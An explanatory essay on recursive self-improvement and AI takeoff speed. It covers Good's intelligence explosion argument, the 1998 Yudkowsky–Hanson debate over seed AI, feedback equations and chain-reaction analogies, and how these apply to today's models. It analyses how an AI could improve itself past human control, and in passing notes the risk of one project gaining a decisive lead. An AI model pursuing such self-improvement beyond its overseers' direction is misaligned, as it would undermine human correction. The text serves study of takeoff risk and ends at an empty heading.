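# Recursive self-improvement and the claim that an AI rewriting its whole system would advance in sharp breakthroughs

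## Self-improving AI and the 1998 dispute over how fast it would go

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI improves itself or its successors, and each gain makes it better at producing the next. Suppose a program can edit its own code. It finds and installs a change that makes it a slightly better programmer. The new version then finds a second change that the old version would have missed, and the process repeats. Ordinary software development lacks this loop, because making a spreadsheet faster doesn't make its engineers better at programming.

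People have long disputed whether such a loop would peter out after a few rounds or carry a program from below human ability to far above it in weeks. In 1998 Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that an AI rewriting itself would get stuck, perhaps for a long time, and then improve sharply, because each gain in intelligence either leads to enough further improvement to keep the process going or does not. He thought a human society avoids such jumps because it mixes minds of many levels, while an AI has more or less a single level. The economist Robin Hanson replied that the easiest improvements come first, that most improvements are small, and that growth comes from whole economies more than from any single mind.

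### Good's argument

Both men were arguing over an idea of the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could start designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. People usually cite a later version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

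The premises of Good's argument support only one round of improvement, in which a machine builds something better than people could have built. An explosion also requires that better machine to make an improvement of similar size, and the next machine to do the same. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers on this missing premise, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. It holds that, within a certain class of systems, raising a system's intelligence by some amount raises the intelligence of the systems it can design by the same amount. Good still thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century.

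Good's definition is also stricter than his argument requires. A machine that was bad at poetry or diplomacy could still start the loop of self-improvement if it were good at designing machines. Yudkowsky's version starts with an even less capable program, one well short of human ability overall.

### Seed AI, and the three quantities

Yudkowsky calls such a program a seed AI, meaning an AI designed to understand, modify and repeatedly improve itself. Much of his argument depends on whether it understands its own architecture, which is how its parts are organised and work together. For example, giving a chess program a memory of past games that its search can consult changes its architecture, while doubling the speed of the search does not.

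Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, described the course of a seed AI with three quantities. Power is raw computing power, the number of operations the hardware performs each second. Efficiency is how well the code uses that power, and he suggested that one could define it as the level of intelligence achievable at each level of power. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems and write code. (In some of his messages from the same weeks he wrote "optimization" for efficiency.)

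Power and efficiency together determine intelligence, and more intelligence lets the AI write better code, which raises efficiency. Power stays roughly fixed in the short run because hardware takes months or years to improve, at least until the AI is intelligent enough to advance chip design itself. Early progress therefore depends almost entirely on how much a gain in intelligence raises efficiency, and how much that gain in efficiency raises intelligence in turn.

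In a message of 27 September 1998, Yudkowsky used the example of an optimising compiler to distinguish efficiency from intelligence. Such a compiler is a program that turns source code into fast machine code. When it is run on its own source code, it produces a faster compiler. But the faster compiler has no new optimisation techniques, so running it on itself again gains nothing. Yudkowsky argued that optimising helps only to the extent that it frees computing power for more intelligence.

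*Singularity Analysis* gives two rough numerical examples to show how much the outcome depends on the starting quantities. In the first, the earliest crude seed AI needs a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. If it later rewrites itself until its code is as efficient as the brain, its old level of intelligence takes up only 1 per cent of the hardware, leaving 99 per cent for new abilities. In the second, human programmers write more efficient code than the brain's own wiring process does, so a seed AI reaches human ability on a tenth of the brain's computing power and has no spare hardware to grow into. Yudkowsky thought that such an AI might stay at the human level for years, through two or three doublings of computing power, though he put the upper limit at ten.

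The AI with the wasteful code therefore has a breakthrough, a run in which each improvement makes enough further ones possible that the total gain is large. The AI with the tidy code hits a bottleneck, a point at which further self-improvement adds almost nothing until something outside changes, such as the arrival of faster hardware or the help of a programmer. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody in 1998 knew which sketch was closer to the truth.

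### The discussion on the Extropians list

The dispute grew out of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay in which the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The idea had prompted many conversations by 1998, but Hanson thought few of them stayed on one topic long enough to examine it properly. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson recounts that he invited 34 people, including Good and Yudkowsky, to write comments. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join a debate on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would lift the limits on human life.

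The philosopher Max More, one of the thirteen, had "no doubt" about human-level AI, but he doubted that it would lead immediately to drastically superintelligent thinkers. This was unusual, because most sceptics denied that AI would reach the human level and tended to grant that superhuman AI would follow quickly if it did. More pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists have not managed to make themselves any smarter with it. He saw no reason why an AI at the same level should do better, and thought enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

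Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised, because it concerned AI and cognitive science and so had an answer. He wrote *Singularity Analysis* partly to give that answer, and posted the relevant extracts to the list on 7 September.

Yudkowsky began his reply by arguing that a "human-level" AI would not be much like a human, because it would combine the full range of human abilities with a computer's speed and accuracy at routine steps. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov merged with Deep Blue, the machine that had beaten him the year before. This player could wonder how to get a queen to some square and have a million moves checked in a fraction of a second. Such an AI, with something like a built-in sense for code in place of our sense for shapes, would program considerably better than the people who built it. Yudkowsky therefore expected progress to halt before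 the human level rather than at it, while the AI could tune its code but did not yet understand its own architecture. His estimate was "a bottleneck followed by a sharp snap upwards, rather than a steady increase". The snap would begin below human ability, pass it rapidly, and end only at a level where the AI could quickly develop powerful new technology.

Yudkowsky then made a stronger case for More's view than More had. All humans have about the same level of intelligence, which might be a coincidence or might reflect a bottleneck that every kind of mind hits. If it is a bottleneck, it is reasonable to expect AIs to stop at the human level too. Yudkowsky answered that people do not wire their own brains. A genetic programme does, and it is far less intelligent than the minds it produces, so if anything has got stuck, it is that programme. I think this answer is too quick to refute More,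 whether or not it defeats the argument from the human plateau.

If humans have plateaued because their genetic programme has stalled, the plateau is little evidence of where a self-editing AI would stop improving. It is also no evidence that the AI would make a sharp breakthrough, and Yudkowsky conceded twice in the essay that More could be right.

In his first reply, on 8 September, Hanson asked what the forecast was based on, if not a comparison with other cases of growing intelligence. Yudkowsky answered an hour later that he had designed the AI and this was how he thought it would work. He argued that analogies would mislead because nothing in nature enhances its own intelligence. He wrote, "A seed AI trajectory consists of a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks", and said that slow improvement would come only from human intervention or added power. His forecast rested on reasoning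 about a design that existed only on paper.

### What came after 1998

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, divided processes of improvement into an improver and a content base, the stock of knowledge or designs that it improves. He called a process strongly self-improving when gains in the content base make the improver itself more intelligent. The paper was published as Yudkowsky (2007) in a collection edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson resumed the dispute on the blog Overcoming Bias, with Hanson expecting a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) framed the dispute in terms of returns, meaning how much more ability an AI gains by reinvesting the ability it has.

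Yudkowsky later declared everything he had written through 2002 "completely obsolete", which covers both *Singularity Analysis* and the original text of *Levels*. The 1998 argument still matters because the later versions kept its core idea, that an AI's improvements also improve whatever makes the next improvement. He became less confident about the details. In 1998 he guessed that architecture would be the last great bottleneck, but by 2002 he wrote that nobody had any idea where open-ended self-improvement would begin, or how fast progress would go from there.

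### Continuation, speed and jumps

People on both sides have often failed to distinguish whether self-improvement continues, how fast it goes, and whether it comes in jumps. For example, three programs might all start the year with a score of 100 on some test of ability. Program A improves by 10 per cent every month and ends the year at about 314. Program B stays at 100 for eleven months and jumps to 314 in the twelfth. A and B improve equally fast over the year, but only B jumps. Program C gains 100 points in the first month, 50 in the second, 25 in the third, and so on. It leads A for eleven months, but its gains shrink so quickly that it will never pass 300.

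Speed and suddenness were also separate in the disputants' forecasts. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson predicted a world economy with AI would double in size every month to every year, which is extraordinarily fast, but that the growth rate would climb gradually as machines took over more of the work. In a message of 10 September 1998, Hanson argued that history shows sudden changes in growth rates but not in levels; the number of Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, did not rise a hundredfold in a few years. Yudkowsky was more firmly committed to the jump than to its speed, and allowed that a seed AI might run slowly enough for people to watch its snap "in slow motion".

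Evidence about one of these questions may therefore not settle the others. A steady doubling time measured over several years shows how fast AI has been improving and counts against jumps during those years. It doesn't rule out a later jump, because a program of type B would also have looked steady in its eleventh month.

Speed matters for catastrophic risk because fast change leaves people less time to notice and correct errors. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the world would have to meet some challenges too quickly for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. Fast progress could also give one project a large lead, since rivals that start a few months behind might not have time to catch up.

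## Why rewriting oneself differs from joining a team

The 1998 forecast of bottlenecks and breakthroughs rests on the claim that when an AI that can rewrite itself gets better, the gain may reach everything it does, including its work on the next improvement. A researcher who gets better at her job, by contrast, helps her team in proportion to her part of the work. This contrast is the main reason to expect such an AI to develop differently from a laboratory that hires good people.

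The argument runs in four steps:

1. A team member's gain in ability touches only that person's share of the team's work.
2. A self-modifying AI can change any of its parts.
3. One of those parts is the improver, the thing that finds and makes improvements.
4. A gain can therefore spread to everything the system does, including making the next improvement.

The comparison with a team is a reconstruction. In his September 1998 messages, Yudkowsky compared an AI with evolution and with human society as a whole. His closest wording to the whole-system claim is in a 2006 message to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI, where he wrote that an AI could turn its "entire intelligence" to improving itself.

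### Constant improvers and changing ones

Yudkowsky first used letters to describe the difference. When evolution shapes human brains, B is optimising A, whereas a seed AI, he wrote on 8 September 1998, is C optimising C. He thought that even people who took control of their own genetics would form a looser loop, because they would change genes, which would then build people.

Hanson answered that human cultures are already fully "self-enhancing" because adults can choose what to teach the young. Yudkowsky replied on 10 September that evolution made people smarter, and smarter people made culture and population grow. But being smart, he argued, did not improve evolution or make people smarter still.

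His 2002 paper turned this into a distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. In the weak kind, the improver's content base grows while its intelligence stays about the same. Human culture is the main example. Knowledge speeds up the growth of knowledge, as when knowing algebra makes physics easier to learn, but people's brains stay roughly the same. In the strong kind, the improver also becomes more intelligent. Acceleration alone is therefore poor evidence of strong self-improvement, because weak self-improvement can also accelerate.

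The same paper describes how an AI would pass from the weak kind to the strong kind, one component at a time. At the start, the programmers have written everything. Suppose the AI then rewrites the routine that searches its memory. Yudkowsky argued that the AI is now part of the cause of that routine, so if anything later makes the AI more intelligent, whether its own work or a programmer's, it may be able to go back and write a better version. This second improvement need not lead to a third. If the AI has taken over only a few small components, the second improvement will also be much smaller than what the programmers are contributing by hand.

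Eric Baum, a computer scientist who had written a book on the nature of thought, told Yudkowsky in 2006 that he saw no real difference between the two kinds. Language, the axiomatic method and the idea of recursion are human discoveries that people pass on through culture. They change how people think, so culture has long been improving the minds that make new discoveries.

Yudkowsky replied that such discoveries are like instructions for pulling levers on a machine that people did not build. A person told to try to falsify theories may learn something important, but carving the same words on a rock accomplishes nothing. Kanzi, a bonobo whom researchers had taught to communicate with people, picked up some human habits of thought, but these did not enable him to attend college. People also cannot make their neurons run at 200 million cycles a second instead of 200 by thinking. Yudkowsky concluded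 that changes at deeper levels of a system give more power.

Baum's examples blur the distinction, since a person who has learned algebra is better at making improvements than one who hasn't. Still, culture can change only what a brain knows and how it approaches a problem, not its circuitry, while an AI might be able to change its equivalent of the circuitry. It is less certain how much an AI would gain from this. Yudkowsky could point to obvious gains from faster hardware, but he offered equally large gains in the brain's built-in software only as "a good bet". He also softened his wording from 2002, no longer saying that a seed AI is strongly self-improving, only that it should be possible to build some minds that are.

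### A community made only of Newtons

Strong self-improvement explains how gains could feed further gains, but not why they should come in jumps. Yudkowsky relied on a second difference between an AI and a society to explain the jumps.

In his message of 27 September 1998, Yudkowsky argued that a society's progress stays steady because it contains a mixture of minds. Geniuses have a limited number of initial insights and eventually pass their prime, so no breakthrough keeps building on itself. Bottlenecks end when another genius turns up. Older scientists who cling to their theories slow progress further. An AI, by contrast, is a single person, and "its level of intelligence is unitary". He immediately conceded that this wasn't necessarily true, only truer of an AI than of a society.

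He then asked his readers to imagine that all the world's physicists had exactly the same brainpower, as if someone had linked them together. They would not arrive at Newton's theory of gravitation until they were all Newtons. They would then stay Newtons for centuries, with no politics or attachment to old ideas to hold them back. Twentieth-century physics would have to wait until they all became Einsteins, who would then remain in their prime. Ideas would come in a burst after each rise in brainpower and then level off. Progress would be less steady than in real physics because the physicists would all be alike.

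The picture shows why uniformity makes progress uneven. If everyone has the same blind spot, nobody can see past it, and the whole field advances at once when they all lose it. But the picture doesn't explain what turns the Newtons into Einsteins. They might work out how to improve their own minds, or an outsider might have to do it for them. A community of identical minds that waited for an outsider would also advance in jumps, without any self-improvement. So the picture supports the claim that an AI's progress would be uneven, but leaves open whether the AI could bring about the next jump on its own.

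### Twenty people and twenty copies

If one member of a team of 20 equally good researchers becomes 10 per cent better, the team's output rises by 0.5 per cent, from 20 units of work a day to 20.1. A search for the next improvement that would have taken the team 100 days now takes about 99.5.

Now suppose the 20 workers are copies of one AI model, and an update makes the model 10 per cent better. Output rises from 20 units to 22. If the copies are also doing the research for the next update, the same 100-day search takes about 91 days. If that search yields another 10 per cent, the one after it takes about 83. (This assumes that every update needs as much work as the last, which Hanson denied.)

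This comparison is a little unfair to the human team. If the researcher improved because she found a better method, she can teach it to the other 19, and the team may improve by the full 10 per cent. The gain is limited to her own share of the work only when it comes from something she can't teach, such as talent or long practice. Even then, her share may be larger than a twentieth. If everyone else spends half the week waiting for her results, making her faster helps all of them. The copies still have an advantage, because copying is quick and complete, while teaching is slow and some of the researchers won't learn the method.

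The comparison also overstates the AI's side, because an AI that can change any part of a system won't necessarily improve all of it. If a program needs 100 seconds for a job and spends 10 of them in one part, an AI that doubles the speed of that part cuts the total to 95 seconds, a saving of 5 per cent. Making the part instantaneous would save only 10 per cent, a limit known as Amdahl's law. The AI's gain depends on how much of the running time was spent in the lines it improved, even if it was allowed to rewrite every line.

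A single change can help nearly everything only if it improves a part that nearly everything uses. Minds seem to have such parts, and they aren't always the obvious ones. The 2002 paper gives the example of the brain area for recognising faces, which may be less specialised, and more useful to an AI, than it looks. Patients who lose the ability to recognise faces tend to have other deficits too, which led the psychologist Susan Carey to suggest that the same area helps people acquire very fine visual expertise of any kind. If so, improving the area for recognising faces might also improve other skills, such as identifying birds.

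Yudkowsky arranged an AI's abilities in layers. Computational subsystems, such as memory search, are at the bottom. They support general cognitive talents, which combine with acquired expertise to support skill in particular fields such as programming. An AI that is good enough at programming can rewrite the lower layers. Changes near the bottom affect the most abilities but also take the most intelligence to make, so a weak AI can improve its expertise long before it can change the parts that would make it better at everything. If that is right, whole-system gains arrive late in an AI's development, after a long period in which its improvements to itself are as local as any team member's.

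### How much of itself an AI could change

Yudkowsky accepted much of this in 2002. He wrote that there is a chicken-and-egg limit on using an AI's intelligence to help build the AI. A young AI would understand only small parts of itself, and only where the programmers had supplied a clear measure of success. It might speed up a sorting routine, for example, because it can time the new version against the old one. It could not sensibly redesign how it forms concepts, because no such measure exists and the change would have effects throughout the system.

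The paper describes four stages in how work is divided between the AI and its programmers. In the first, the AI is no more useful than an ordinary optimising compiler. In the second, it improves a handful of components, which is a useful sign of progress but hardly speeds up the project. In the third, it does a significant portion of the work, but the creativity still comes almost entirely from people. In the fourth, the AI and the programmers make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it or have more time for it. The paper mentions the obvious later stages, in which the AI matches and then surpasses the programmers, but does not include them in the four. In none of the four does the AI control its whole architecture in any useful sense.

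So control over one's own design comes in degrees, and Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2008 about nanotechnology, here meaning tiny factories that build things atom by atom, including more factories. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the blog posts from that year's dispute, including one in which he observed that such a factory might make 25, 50, 90 or 99 per cent of itself and still need an expensive chip from outside. Several countries could be racing to build one, and none of them would gain self-replication overnight. The same reasoning applies to an AI that takes over its own design piece by piece. Its gains would reach more of the system each year, and the whole-system claim alone gives no reason why the last few pieces must matter more than the earlier ones. Yudkowsky did think they would, but for a separate reason. He expected a sudden change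 once an AI understood the theory of AI as well as its researchers did.

The argument depends on the AI built in one round designing the AI in the next. An AI that writes a better AI from scratch and hands the research over to it gets the same benefit as one that edits its own code. People who build an excellent AI and then design its successor themselves don't get this benefit, because their own minds are no better than before.

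Yudkowsky expected the gains to stay inside one system because, as he argued in another of the 2008 posts, it is far easier to change one's own source code than to sell the change to a friend who runs on different code. He thought even two AIs with identical code would have trouble exchanging what they had learned, because each would have formed its own concepts. He noted that nobody writing a new AI program at the time bought ready-made learned content for it. Developers now routinely download a trained model and build on it, and they can pass on a skill by training one model on the output of another. Gains still transfer more easily between copies of one model than between different models, but sharing them between different models is easier than he expected.

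### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson's counterexample was a firm called UberTool. In November 2008 he asked readers to imagine they were investors reviewing its business plan. Under the plan, the company would spend millions on a set of tools, using each to help improve the others. It would sell little along the way and keep its best tools for its own tool-builders. When it finally emerged, its costs would be so low that it could dominate most industries. Hanson questioned why investors should believe this, since tools that improve tools are common, bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and no more than three in all of history had substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

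He also gave a real example, Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that people should use computers to get better at solving problems, including the problem of building better computer tools. He gathered a skilled team, which gave a famous demonstration in San Francisco in 1968 that included the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people had used any of them. If any small group could get far ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own tools, this one seemed likely to. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up.

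Hanson doubted that Engelbart had missed some key idea. He thought that even traveling through time to see modern software would not have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also depend on thousands of small insights that build up across a large community of makers and users. He said he could not see why an AI should have a bigger cumulative advantage than a human team with tools.

Yudkowsky replied, also in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky, that Engelbart's loop did little to speed up people's thinking or the work done outside their firm. Cutting and pasting is quicker than retyping, but most of the labour of writing lies in thinking of good sentences and arguments, which a text editor doesn't do. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the effort went into using the typewriter, an expected gain of 20 per cent would have been 2 per cent. Similarly, a firm that produces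 1 per cent of the progress it uses, and becomes 50 per cent better at producing it, speeds up its progress by half of 1 per cent. The other 99 per cent comes from chip makers, universities and other firms, whose staff are no cleverer than they were.

He argued that an UberTool that was itself a mind would be different if it could take over more and more of the intellectual work that the outside world now does.

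This convincingly explains Engelbart's failure and answers Hanson's charge that the two cases are alike. But the same arithmetic also applies to the AI. The size of a whole-system gain depends on how much of the relevant work the system does itself, and an AI that can rewrite all of its own code may still depend on other people's chips, data and discoveries. Suppose an AI produces a fifth of the progress that goes into its successors. If it becomes 50 per cent better at that work, the project speeds up by only 10 per cent. That is twenty times the figure for Yudkowsky's example firm, but well below 50 per cent. Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed mainly about how much of the world's research a single AI could take on, and how soon, and less about what self-improvement does.

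### How far the claim fits today's models

A present-day AI system consists mainly of weights, the learned numbers inside the model, and a scaffold, the ordinary program around the model that supplies prompts, tools and memory. A company may run many thousands of copies of a model at once, all with the same weights. When it replaces the weights with better ones, all the copies improve together, as in the example of the 20 copies. Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to take this form. In 2002 he thought it possible that no project would ever choose to divide its hardware among several AIs, since people work in groups only because they can't build one big person. He wrote that six humans have a fair advantage over one, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. Developers now both train large models and run many copies of each.

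Shared weights make the fourth step of the argument more plausible, but the way those weights change makes the second step less plausible. A seed AI was supposed to read its own code, understand it and write something better. A large model's weights are billions of numbers with no comments or obvious divisions. Developers improve them mostly by training, which automatically adjusts the numbers using a huge supply of examples. A model can write the code for a training run, produce some of the examples or suggest what to try, but it can't simply read its weights and fix what is wrong. It can rewrite its scaffold directly, because the scaffold is ordinary code, but doing so doesn't change the weights.

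Training also takes time that a cleverer model doesn't automatically shorten. If 100 days of research lead to a 60-day training run, a new version arrives every 160 days. If the model becomes 10 per cent faster at research, the cycle falls to about 151 days, compared with about 145 if the whole process were 10 per cent faster.

Between training runs, the copies behave much like a human team. If one of them works out a useful trick during a task, the others don't acquire it unless that copy writes it down where they will look or the developers include it in the next round of training. Until then, the trick improves only one share of the work, as a person's does in the first step. When the developers release new weights, all the copies improve on the same day. Users would see jumps in ability on this schedule even if the underlying research advanced at a steady pace. Releasing gains together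 doesn't make them breakthroughs in Yudkowsky's sense, which requires each gain to bring about the next ones.

An update is also unlikely to be 10 per cent better at everything. Training on programming problems may greatly improve a model's code but do little to improve its judgement about which experiment is worth running. The 2002 paper itself states that there are no grounds for expecting an AI to have a human balance of skills, which is hard to reconcile with the 1998 remark that an AI's level of intelligence is unitary. Every member of a community of AI physicists might calculate as well as Newton but choose problems only as well as an average student.

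That unevenness matters because improving a system involves choosing what to change, making the change, and judging whether it worked. The German news magazine Der Spiegel (2026) reported one expert's view that current models fall short of genuine recursive self-improvement, partly because humans still decide which part of the code the AI should work on. Anthropic said that its developers were using AI to write more than 80 per cent of the code for its AI systems, but according to the magazine they had to check that code line by line because the AI too often invented something that didn't work. This is close to the third of the four stages in Yudkowsky's 2002 list, where the AI does much of the work and people still direct it. A better model speeds up the writing at once, but it speeds up the choosing and checking only as far as people are willing to hand those over, or as its code becomes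 reliable enough to need less checking.

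## When feedback stalls, grows steadily or runs away

An AI that can improve the part of itself that makes improvements may still gain little. If a 10 per cent gain in programming ability leads to a further gain of only 1 per cent, and that leads to a tenth of a per cent, improvement nearly stops after two rounds. Yudkowsky's forecast of bottlenecks and breakthroughs therefore depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before it. In September 1998 he and Hanson tried to express this in equations.

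### From three quantities to equations

In Yudkowsky's *Singularity Analysis*, the loop in which intelligence and efficiency raise each other depends on the slope of a graph of efficiency against intelligence. Where the curve is steep, a slightly more intelligent AI writes much more efficient code, which frees computing power and makes the AI more intelligent again. Where the curve flattens, extra intelligence adds almost no efficiency, and the AI hits a bottleneck. Yudkowsky used "Transcend Point" for the level at which each increment of intelligence leads to another that is at least as large, or large enough to sustain the loop. He left open whether the loop would then continue forever, reach infinity in a finite time, or stop far above human intelligence.

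Hanson called the argument muddled, since positive feedback had existed for a long time without causing a break with history. On 24 September Hanson offered a translation. Let P be power, O efficiency and I intelligence, and let a prime mark stand for the rate at which a quantity changes over time. Then:

P' = A(P,O,I)

O' = B(P,O,I)

I' = C(P,O,I)

A, B and C are unknown functions. B, for example, gives the rate at which the AI would improve its efficiency if it worked on nothing else, given its current power, efficiency and intelligence. An AI that split its time equally between efficiency and intelligence would improve efficiency at half the rate B and intelligence at half the rate C.

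Yudkowsky replied "Exactly" on 1 October, with one reservation. A weak AI might design chips, but they would be worse than those people already make, so its work would add nothing to P. He therefore usually set A to zero and held power constant, which left a loop between O and I. He imagined the AI raising its intelligence until it got stuck, then its efficiency until it got stuck again, and alternating until it could improve neither.

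Hanson also asked what the "sum" was in Yudkowsky's claim that a small sum meant a bottleneck and a large one a breakthrough. Yudkowsky explained that when power and efficiency stay fixed, it is the total of the AI's successive gains in intelligence. The first gain, g₁, is C(P, O, I). That gain raises the AI's intelligence, so the second gain, g₂, is C(P, O, I + g₁), and the third is C(P, O, I + g₁ + g₂).

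C is a rate in Hanson's equations, measured in intelligence per day or month, but the sum implicitly treats it as an amount. In a message of 27 September, Yudkowsky had defined an increment as everything an AI can achieve at a given level of power, efficiency and intelligence. The sum therefore gives how far the AI will get but not how long it will take. Yudkowsky guessed separately that any given version of the AI would either reach its full potential within a few hours or get bogged down in a run that would take centuries.

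Hanson's most serious complaint was that Yudkowsky had listed a breakthrough as one logical possibility without giving a reason to expect it. In reply, Yudkowsky guessed that an AI with 10 trillion operations a second, human-level efficiency and the ability to design architectures would not get stuck before it was intelligent enough to develop nanotechnology. He also claimed, more generally, that equations with this kind of feedback always produce a curve that is "either flat or sharp".

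### How far a chain of gains goes

Sharp breakthroughs could come from gains that trigger further gains. In the simplest model, each gain triggers another k times its size. If the first gain is 1 point, the total is 1 + k + k² + k³ + … The gains after the first add up to k times the total, so the total T equals 1 + kT, which gives T = 1/(1−k) when k is below 1. The total is 2 points when k = 0.5, 10 when k = 0.9 and 100 when k = 0.99. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

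The same small increase in k therefore raises the total far more when k is close to 1. Increasing k from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the total from 2 to 2.5, while increasing it from 0.89 to 0.99 raises the total from about 9 to 100. Programmers who improved k at a steady pace would see modest results for a long time and then very large ones.

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky (2008) illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. In the reactor, k was the average number of neutrons that each neutron led to in the next generation. Each time Fermi had a control rod pulled out a little further, the radiation rose and levelled off. After one more pull of twelve inches, k reached 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down. If k had been 0.9994, each neutron would have led to about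 1,700 in total, and the radiation would have levelled off again.

The reactor also shows that k alone does not determine speed. As Yudkowsky explained in 2013, about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, and the reaction needed them to keep going. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give a k of 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times faster than it did. Similarly, if an AI has a k of 1.05, its gains double in size about every 14 rounds, which would take 14 hours if each round took an hour, or 14 years if each took a year.

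An AI's k is also unlikely to stay the same, because the AI can't keep making the same improvement to the same line of code. Suppose k starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.1 with every round. The gains are 1, 1.2, 1.32, 1.32, 1.19 and so on, and they total about 8.4, which is less than the total of 10 from a k that stays at 0.9. A k above 1 today would therefore not show that a large breakthrough was coming.

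In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) developed a modern version of k that can change in this way. He divides the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this ratio is above 1, the effect of a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next. Hiring more researchers speeds up progress but, in the simplest form of his model, doesn't change the ratio. Progress can therefore be fast while the ratio is below 1, and the ratio can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. It can also fall below 1 again as a line of research approaches its limits.

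In Burtsev's model, several laboratories can also pass 1 together when none of them does so alone. For example, suppose a gain at either of two similar laboratories triggers 0.6 times as much progress there and 0.5 times as much at the other. Neither laboratory would sustain a runaway by itself, but each gain triggers 1.1 times as much progress across the two. If this is right, a research community that shares its results could produce a runaway even if no AI rewrites its whole architecture.

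In his message of 27 September, Yudkowsky compared a self-improving AI to a climber on a ladder. Each rung is a level of intelligence, labelled with how far up a climber standing on it can reach. When the climber gets to a new rung, its arms grow, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. It keeps climbing if its arms grow long enough to grasp the next rung, and otherwise stays where it is until a human helps it up.

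Suppose the climber's arms grow by 16 centimetres before the first try, 8 before the second, then 4, then 2, and so on. They will have grown by 30 centimetres after four tries, and will never grow by more than 32. A climber who needs 29 extra centimetres to reach the next rung gets there on the fourth try, but one who needs 33 never does. This is why Yudkowsky thought that a climber who failed on the fourth try was almost certain to fail on the sixteenth.

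Climbers stop suddenly on the ladder because it has gaps between its rungs. On a ramp, a climber with shorter arms would only go up more slowly. Yudkowsky meant his claim about equations to show that feedback makes growth flat or sharp even without such gaps.

### Whether growth must be flat or sharp

In his message of 1 October, Yudkowsky wrote the feedback as y' = f(y), where y is the AI's ability and f gives its rate of improvement at each level. He claimed that for any reasonable f the curve is either flat or sharp, because improvements either keep producing more improvements or die out.

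A simple family of functions, y' = c·y^p, is enough to test this. The constant c sets the overall speed, and the growth exponent p determines how strongly the rate of progress, y', depends on the level already reached, y. If p is 0, a more able AI improves no faster than a less able one. An AI with four times the ability improves twice as fast if p is 0.5, four times as fast if p is 1, and eight times as fast if p is 1.5.

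Starting from y = 1, the solution is y = (1 + (1−p)ct)^(1/(1−p)), except at p = 1, where it is e^(ct). With c = 1, ability grows as follows:

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | about 22,000 | none |

With p = 1.5 the solution is (1−t/2)^−2, which rises sharply. Ability is 4 at time 1, 400 at time 1.9, and infinite at time 2. With p = 0.5 the solution is (1+t/2)², which keeps growing without a surge. With p = 1 ability grows enormously, but it multiplies by the same 2.7 in every unit of time, so no moment stands out as the breakthrough. The last two curves are neither flat nor abrupt, so the general claim is false as stated.

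Yudkowsky's message itself contained a counterexample. A few lines after making the claim, he described ordinary technological progress with the equation t' = t, where t is the level of technology, and noted that it gives exponential growth. That equation also has the form y' = f(y). He thought t' = e^t would be more realistic if technology also raised intelligence, and that equation does run away, with t becoming infinite in a finite time. If t starts at zero, it is only 0.7 halfway through that time, 2.3 after nine-tenths of it and 4.6 after 99 per cent.

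One can use such equations without believing in infinite ability, since a real process would depart from them before that point. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, gives a further reason for caution. Self-improvement happens in rounds, and a finite number of rounds with finite gains can't add up to infinity. If the AI with p = 1.5 improves once per unit of time, its ability goes from 1 to 2, 4.8, 15, 76, 740 and then about 21,000. This growth is still very fast, but at time 2, when the smooth equation has reached infinity, the AI's ability is below 5.

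The same paper points out that the shape of the curve depends on how one measures ability. Chess programs improve roughly linearly in Elo, the usual rating scale, but Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs improve exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. If ability becomes infinite at some moment, its logarithm does too, so switching to a logarithmic scale can't remove the runaway. Some other changes of scale can, such as measuring a program's success rate instead of its average time between errors, because an infinite time between errors corresponds to a success rate of 100 per cent.

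### The argument from fine tuning

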